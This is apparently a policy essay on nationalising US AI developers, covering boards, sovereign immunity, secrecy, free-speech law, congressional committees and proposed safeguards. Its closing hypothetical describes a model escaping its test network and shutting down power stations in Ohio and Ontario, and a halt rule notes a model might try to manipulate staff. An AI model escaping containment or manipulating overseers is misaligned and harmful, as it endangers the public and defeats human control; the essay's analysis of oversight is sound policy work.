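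Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if the first project to build AGI gained an overwhelming lead, whoever controlled it might in effect govern the world. Nobody has designed or tested company boards for that role. A chief executive could outwit, collude with or ignore the board, and even if the system worked, power would belong to the largest shareholders, who are a small part of society. Forethought therefore thinks this possibility is a reason to prefer a project led by governments, preferably several democratic ones together, but stresses that it is weighing only this scenario and leaves out many other considerations.

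A board's formal power can mean little in practice. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after nearly all of the staff threatened to leave. The employees had more power than the board, but they would have much less if AI systems could do their jobs.

| | Chief executive of a private developer | President in charge of a merged state developer |
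|---|---|---|
| Who can remove them | The board, or the shareholders if no founder controls the votes | Voters, after up to four years; Congress, if two-thirds of the Senate votes to convict |
| Who can overrule them | Courts, regulators and the government | Courts and Congress, which rely on executive officials to carry out their decisions |
| Who else in the country has similar AI | Rival developers | Perhaps nobody |
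| What force they command | None | The armed forces and federal police |

Voters can vote out a president but not Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They can do so only at elections, though, and with a new model every few months, a president could make decisions about a dozen models before the next one. To judge those decisions, voters would also need to know what the models could do.

The president's control of armed force is the most important difference. In the same article, Forethought considers a private company less likely than a government project to end up ruling the world, because the company's government starts with far more hard power and can monitor the company and take it over. Nobody inside the country could do the same to the government. But a company that hid its progress for long enough, or whose models already ran the army's systems, might no longer be easy to take over.

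### "Central government AI"

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made the conservative case against public ownership in June 2026. He argued that conservatives who fear a digital currency run by the central bank should fear a "central government AI" even more (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Sacks predicted that such a system would rewrite history, enforce ideological conformity and watch Americans on a mass scale. It could also make public benefits depend on approved behaviour. He thought it might be used against conservatives, and that the United States would gain little by beating China if it ended up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

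He is right that an AI which millions of people consult every day would be a powerful tool for propaganda and surveillance. But a government doesn't need to own a developer to misuse its models. It can press a private company to change them, as the Pentagon tried with Anthropic. The Sanders bill also wouldn't create one central AI, since the companies would remain separate, although a single commission would hold half the votes in each.

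The left's democratic case starts with the power of the current owners. Sanders objects that a "handful of billionaires" are deciding the future of humanity with almost no democratic input, and he wants workers, parents, teachers and scientists to decide it instead. According to his office's announcement, the commission would take these decisions away from "fewer than a dozen Big Tech oligarchs".

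The seven commissioners would also be fewer than a dozen people, and voters would not choose them directly. Their claim to be more democratic depends on the elected politicians who pick them and, since *Slaughter*, mostly on the president. Sanders's supporters might like the commission less if they imagined Trump dismissing its members. Sacks's supporters might reconsider private control if they imagined an executive they distrusted in charge of the only superintelligent model.

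Sacks and Sanders both fear that a few people will use AI to control everyone else, but they disagree about who is more likely to do it and who would be easier to stop. Sacks worries more about the government because it can punish people, and he sees private ownership as a barrier to that. His case is weakest if a company could become too powerful for the government to restrain. Sanders worries more about executives because nobody elected them, and he trusts elections to keep officials honest. That trust is least justified if a government with the best AI could manipulate or ignore elections.

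Davidson and colleagues propose contracts that give both the developer and the government a veto over especially dangerous projects, so that neither an executive nor a president could go ahead alone. But the company's veto works only if the president can't dismiss the person who uses it, so the arrangement needs a developer that the government doesn't own.

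## How could a nationalised developer be held to account?

Nationalisation would remove some of the checks that a private developer faces and add others. A president who can dismiss the managers of a state-owned developer can still lose an election, a lawsuit or a vote on the budget.

| Check | Private developer | State-owned developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Victims can sue for damages, often before a jury | Victims can sue only where Congress has consented |
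| Regulators | Federal and state regulators can act against it | Federal regulators work for the same president; state regulators need Congress's consent |
| Owners | Investors can sell their shares or vote out directors | Taxpayers can't sell, but Congress can cut the budget |
| Rivals and customers | Rivals look for faults, and customers can leave | The same, unless the government merges the developers |
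| Disclosure | A listed company must tell investors about serious risks | Anyone can request records, but officials can withhold secret ones |
| Auditors | Mostly firms that the company hires | Inspectors general inside the government, and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress |
| Constitutional rights | Don't bind the company | Bind the developer |
| Voters | Elect the people who regulate it | Elect the people who run it |

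Managers of state-owned companies also face less discipline than private managers, because nobody can take over their company and governments rarely let it go bankrupt. The usual international advice on this problem comes from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies. In its *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024), the OECD advises that a state company should be at least as accountable to the public as a listed company is to its shareholders. The advice isn't binding, and it covers companies that sell goods or services, not bodies that do the government's own work. It would apply to a nationalised ChatGPT business, but probably not to a secret laboratory that builds models for the armed forces.

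The OECD advises governments to set a state-owned company's goals and then leave its managers alone, because ministers tend to meddle for political reasons. But supporters of nationalisation want ministers to be able to delay a model. Congress could reduce this conflict by writing the power to order a delay into the developer's mandate from the start and requiring the government to publish each order.

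### Suing the government

Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the US government without its consent. Until 1946, people injured by a careless federal employee could get compensation only if Congress passed a special bill for them. The Federal Tort Claims Act then allowed many such claims to go to court. Contino and Kuersten (2023), in *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*, put the government's payments under the Act at about $525 million in the 2022 fiscal year.

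In one respect the government is a better defendant than a company. In the trillion-dollar example, victims could recover only 6% of their losses even if the company kept its full value, whereas the US Treasury can pay almost any judgment. But Congress and the courts have kept many kinds of claim out of the Act, and several of them matter for AI:

- The government isn't liable for harm that people suffer abroad, even if officials made the mistake in California. That excludes about 96% of the world's population.
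- It isn't liable for the combat activities of its forces in wartime, or for almost any injury that soldiers suffer in connection with their service.
- It isn't liable for libel or misrepresentation, so someone whom a state-run chatbot falsely called a murderer probably couldn't sue the government for damages.
- It is liable only if an employee did something wrong. A company that does unusually dangerous work may owe damages however careful it was, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the government doesn't.
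- It isn't liable for decisions that involve policy judgement, which lawyers call the discretionary function exception.

Contino and Kuersten describe the last exception as one of the most frequently litigated. The government has used it to defeat claims over radiation, asbestos and Agent Orange, a toxic herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. Courts ask whether the employee had a choice and, if so, whether it was the kind of choice that depends on public policy. The exception shields the government from liability only if both answers are yes.

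The exact wording of a safety rule can therefore decide a case. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who had caught polio from an oral vaccine argued that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the regulations required. The Supreme Court let the family sue because officials had no right to skip that step. In another case, a prisoner whom gang members had stabbed argued that the prison should have housed him separately. A federal appeals court rejected that claim because the rules allowed officials to separate prisoners but did not require it.

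Officials who want to avoid lawsuits have a reason to write vague rules. If a rule says staff "must test every model for hacking skill before connecting it to the internet", victims could sue if someone skipped the test. They probably couldn't if the rule only says staff "should test models where appropriate".

Courts may also treat an ordinary mistake as a policy choice. In 2017 FBI agents near Atlanta followed a satellite navigation device to the wrong house, broke down the Martin family's door and held them at gunpoint. A lower court rejected the family's negligence claims because the agents had discretion over how to prepare for the raid. The Supreme Court revived the lawsuit in June 2025, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025), it did not decide whether the exception for discretionary decisions covers raids on the wrong house. Justice Sotomayor,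 joined by Justice Jackson, doubted that it does. An engineer who loads the wrong settings into a state-owned model's safety filter is in a similar position to those agents, so people harmed by the model would find it easier to sue if her view prevailed.

Whom victims could sue would also depend on the developer's legal form. If a contractor ran it, as at Los Alamos, victims generally couldn't sue the government for the contractor's carelessness, but they could sue the contractor. The contractor might escape liability by showing that the government had ordered the action that caused the harm. Congress can remove this defence by law. In litigation over Hanford, an appeals court ruled that a federal law on nuclear accidents prevented contractors from using it.

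A corporation like the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) would be easier to sue. Congress left the TVA out of the Federal Tort Claims Act and let people sue it directly. In *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019), a man whose boat had hit a TVA power line argued that TVA workers had been careless. The Supreme Court held that the TVA couldn't use the discretionary function exception, and that it was as liable for its commercial activities as a private company would be. A nationalised developer on this model would have little special protection from lawsuits when selling chatbots, though it might still have some when working for the armed forces.

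Even a successful claim would put less pressure on a federal agency than on a company. A separate Treasury fund pays most large judgments, so the agency keeps its budget. Victims can't get punitive damages (extra money to punish the wrongdoer), and the employees who caused the harm usually don't have to pay anything themselves. State ownership might make victims more likely to be paid while weakening the incentive to avoid the harm.

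### What the government can keep secret

People who are allowed to sue still need evidence. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to show the accident report even to the judge. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted this refusal on grounds of national security. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and gave no important details of the secret equipment.

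Nationalisation would open some records. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request documents from a federal agency, whereas OpenAI can ignore such a request. But agencies can withhold classified information, and the executive branch decides what to classify. The law can also work very slowly. In 1986, campaigners and journalists helped to force the release of documents revealing that the Hanford nuclear site had emitted a cloud of radioactive iodine in 1949.

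Congress could make AI more secret than most government work. Under the atomic energy laws, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private scientist, creates it. If Congress treated frontier AI the same way, university researchers who found a dangerous flaw in a state-owned model might commit a crime by publishing it.

Private developers keep secrets too, and one could hide an unreleased model from outsiders. But leaking from a private company is usually less risky. An employee who reveals a company's safety test results may lose their job and be sued, while an official who reveals classified results may go to prison. Rival developers also study each other's products closely, and merging them would end that scrutiny within the country.

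### What would free-speech law mean for a state-run chatbot?

The US Constitution limits governments much more than companies. The First Amendment doesn't stop Anthropic from refusing to serve people whose politics it dislikes, but it would stop a federal agency.

A government can't escape these limits by setting up a corporation. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, refused to display an artist's political advertisement at Penn Station in New York. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment bound Amtrak because Congress had created it to serve public goals and the government had permanent power to appoint most of its directors. A fully nationalised OpenAI would probably meet that test. A company under Senator Sanders's bill might not, since the public fund would choose only about half of the directors and Congress would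 not have created the company.

Whether officials could slant the chatbot's answers is harder to predict, because two lines of cases point in opposite directions:

- When a government speaks for itself, it can take sides. A health department can urge people to get vaccinated without giving equal space to opponents. If a chatbot's answers are the government's own speech, officials could make it praise the president's economic policy.
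- When a government helps other people to express themselves, it can't favour one side. In *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), a state university paid for student publications but refused to pay for a Christian one, and lost. By that reasoning, a state-run chatbot that helped people write leaflets for the president would also have to help his opponents.

A chatbot both writes its own answers and helps users express their views. It might answer a question about tariffs and then polish a speech the user has written against them. Courts would probably protect the user's speech better than the chatbot's answer, and the answer could influence far more voters.

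Free-speech law could also complicate safety by making a state developer more permissive than the company it replaced. A private developer can refuse borderline requests without explaining itself, but a state developer that refused to discuss an extremist movement, for instance, might have to defend that refusal in court. Its chatbot could almost certainly still refuse to design a pathogen. In 2003 the Supreme Court let Congress require public libraries to filter obscene images as a condition of federal funding, and the case for refusing to design a pathogen is stronger.

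Users could also lose privacy. Police who want someone's conversations with ChatGPT need a warrant or another legal order, which OpenAI can challenge. If the government ran ChatGPT, it would already hold those conversations. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts when federal agencies can share personal records or keep files on people's political activities, but it has exceptions for law enforcement.

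### The committee that wanted more reactors

Congress could give a committee full access to the developer's secrets. It did this for atomic energy in 1946, when it created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, people who have studied the joint committee consider it one of the most powerful in the history of Congress. Its nine senators and nine representatives had charge of every bill on atomic energy, and the law required the AEC to keep them "fully and currently informed". From 1951 the AEC had to give the committee 30 days' notice of plans to share nuclear secrets with other countries, which gave the committee time to block them. Congress later extended this requirement to other decisions.

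The joint committee's access to secrets set it apart from the rest of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington served for 18 years on the committee that oversees the armed forces, but he learned how many atomic weapons they had and where they kept them only after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

The committee used this power mainly to make the programme bigger. Its members shared a commitment to nuclear power, and from late 1949 they pressed a willing but cautious AEC to expand. One scholar credited them with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who studied the committee in 1961, thought the country would have invested substantially less in atomic energy under ordinary committees. When Eisenhower nominated John McCone to lead the AEC in 1958, the committee approved him only after he promised to follow its vision.

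Symington was shocked by how close the committee was to the AEC and the Pentagon. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and Congress abolished it the next year. Congress had already broken up the AEC.

The joint committee had the information and authority that overseers usually lack. It failed as a check on safety because all its members wanted more of what the agency was making, and because its secrecy kept other members of Congress from questioning its judgement. An AI committee whose members all put beating China first would probably also push the developer to move faster. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting how long members serve and giving access to cleared members of several committees, including those that deal with health and civil liberties.

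A new committee could also no longer block executive decisions on its own. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can do so only by passing a law, which the president can veto. The intelligence committees have inherited the right to be "fully and currently informed", but a committee that learned of a dangerous training run couldn't forbid it without such a law.

### Safeguards and how a government might evade them

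*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards for a single American project without taking a position on whether the government should start one. It largely sets aside the danger that the project would concentrate power, so most of its proposals assume leaders who want to avoid a disaster but might make mistakes. The safeguards would face a harder test under a government that found them inconvenient.

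#### A regulator separate from the owner

The OECD recommends that governments separate the officials who act as a company's owner from those who regulate it, make policy for its industry or buy its products. In the United States, all of these officials would answer to the same president. The Justice Department has long maintained that one federal agency can't sue another, because the president should settle their disputes.

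A president can't dismiss state regulators, so they are harder to control. But federal bodies are normally immune from state law, so nationalisation would by default release OpenAI from California's rules on safety frameworks and incident reports. Congress can waive that immunity. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio couldn't fine the Department of Energy for past waste violations at a uranium plant, and within months Congress changed the law to let states fine federal sites over hazardous waste. A similar waiver for AI would be one of the stronger safeguards, though the federal government could still keep state inspectors out by refusing them security clearances.

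#### Published rules for the model's behaviour

With a published rulebook, people would know what a state-owned model may do, such as whether it may help monitor protesters. The government could evade the rulebook by training a secret version of the model for its own use, or by writing rules too vague to break. The rulebook should cover every version of the model, and independent testers should check that each one complies. Its most important rules should be specific commands, so that people harmed by a breach have a better chance in court.

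#### Approval by several people

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create a board of civilian experts with binding authority. Technical staff would have to give the board a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step is safe) at four stages: before a large training run, after its first phase, before staff use the model internally, and before the model gets access to new systems or data. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step. She admits that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so her rule would probably force the project to pause.

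One of her models is a board that oversees safety at the nuclear weapons plants, but it can only make recommendations, which the Department of Energy may reject. The closest comparison she finds for binding authority is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members set safety rules that reactor owners must follow. Since the *Slaughter* ruling, however, a president could probably dismiss the members of her proposed board. Because she limits the board to technical safety, he could also keep a dangerous step outside its authority by calling it a strategic decision.

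An approval requirement is harder to evade if the approver is outside the executive branch, such as an allied government. Forethought thinks much of the value of an international project would come from making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

#### Protection for whistleblowers

Staff will usually notice a danger first. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a formal channel for dissent like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three reviews a technical objection and the objector can appeal. She would also let a colleague present the case to keep the objector anonymous. The law that protects contractors' employees covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove for an AI system that might escape control at some unknown time. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe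 less likely.

A hostile government could dismiss the people who enforce these protections, as President Trump did in February 2025 when he fired the head of the office that protects federal whistleblowers. It could also revoke a whistleblower's security clearance, which would prevent a researcher from continuing to work on the project. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court left decisions about clearances largely to the executive branch. Staff would be better protected if the law let them report concerns directly to cleared members of Congress from both parties.

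#### Outside auditors with security clearance

The OECD wants an independent outside auditor to check a state company's accounts every year, in addition to the government's own auditors. A nationalised AI developer would also need independent outside checks on safety. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a special inspector general with technical staff, like the one who examined spending on Afghanistan's reconstruction, and a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. She would keep that team apart from the people who manage the risk, who might be tempted to lower the estimate to justify a decision.

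Inspectors general can demand documents, but a president can dismiss them, and Trump removed about 17 in one night in January 2025. The defence secretary can also stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating certain secret matters, but he must tell Congress. The Government Accountability Office is more secure, since its head works for Congress and serves a 15-year term that the president can't cut short. The office would need to hire AI experts, and the executive branch could delay their clearances. Congress could then withhold the project's money until the auditors had access.

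#### An expiry date

An expiry date would make it easier for Congress to end a president's power to run a national AI project. If the power were permanent, Congress could take it back only by overriding his veto. If it expired after three years, he would need a majority of both houses to keep it. An expiry date would also force the kind of regular review that the OECD recommends, in which a government has to explain why it still owns a company.

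An expiry date for nationalisation works only if renewal requires a new law. National emergencies in the United States end after a year unless the president extends them, and presidents have extended the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. Congress would also have to decide in advance what happens to the models and data centres, because letting the law expire wouldn't restore the private rivals the government bought.

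### A blackout in Ohio and Ontario

Suppose a merged state project, run as a civilian agency, is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model. The model escapes its test network and shuts down power stations in Ohio and in Ontario, Canada. Fifty people die in Ohio and ten in Ontario. An engineer had skipped a check on the test network because the project was behind schedule.

#### Who learns of it?

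The project's technical staff would probably be the first to know of a danger. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests an emergency channel that would alert the president, the board, the auditors and the risk team. It would be based on the system that American intelligence agencies use for urgent warnings, which in its first year cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

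The public would see a blackout but not its cause, so officials could blame foreign hackers. A private developer might also blame hackers, but it would have to deceive federal investigators, and it would break state law if it didn't report the incident. In the nationalised project, the investigators and those responsible would have the same boss. The law should therefore require the project to report such incidents to congressional leaders of both parties and the affected states at the same time as it reports them to the president.

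#### Who can sue?

| Victim | Against the state project | Against a private developer |
|---|---|---|
| A family in Ohio | Can sue if the engineer broke a specific binding rule; otherwise the government may claim that the decision was a policy choice | Can sue, though the company may not be able to pay every victim |
| A family in Ontario | Can't sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act | Can try to sue in Canada or the United States |
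| The family of a soldier who died on duty at a base in Ohio | Almost certainly can't sue | Can sue |

The Ohio family would have two years to send the agency a written claim for a definite sum, and usually couldn't recover more than that sum later. If the agency rejected the claim or took longer than six months, the family could sue in federal court, where a judge would decide the case without a jury. The government might then refuse to release the test records, as the Air Force did with its accident report. The Ontario family could only ask Congress for a special bill, as Americans did before 1946, or hope that Canada negotiated a settlement.

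#### Who can order a halt?

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run by telling one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it tried to manipulate them. Toyota gives its assembly workers a similar power to stop the production line. Staff would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and increasingly senior people would have to approve any extension. The president could also order an immediate halt. No training run was under way during the test that caused the blackout, so the same rules should also apply to tests like it.

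Congress and the courts could act only slowly. Congress could pass a law or cut off the project's money, but the president could veto either. A court could order the agency to follow its own rules, though judges are reluctant to interfere with national security. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on the Navy's use of sonar in training, even though the sonar might harm whales.

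The harder decision comes a week later, when the president wants to restart the tests because China is catching up. The board should have to approve the restart by a supermajority of all its seats, including empty ones, so that he gains nothing by dismissing opponents. He could still ignore the board, and then someone would have to refuse his order or take him to court.

If the model had escaped without causing a blackout, nobody could have sued for damages, because nobody would have suffered a loss. The public would probably have found out only if a staff member had told someone outside the project.
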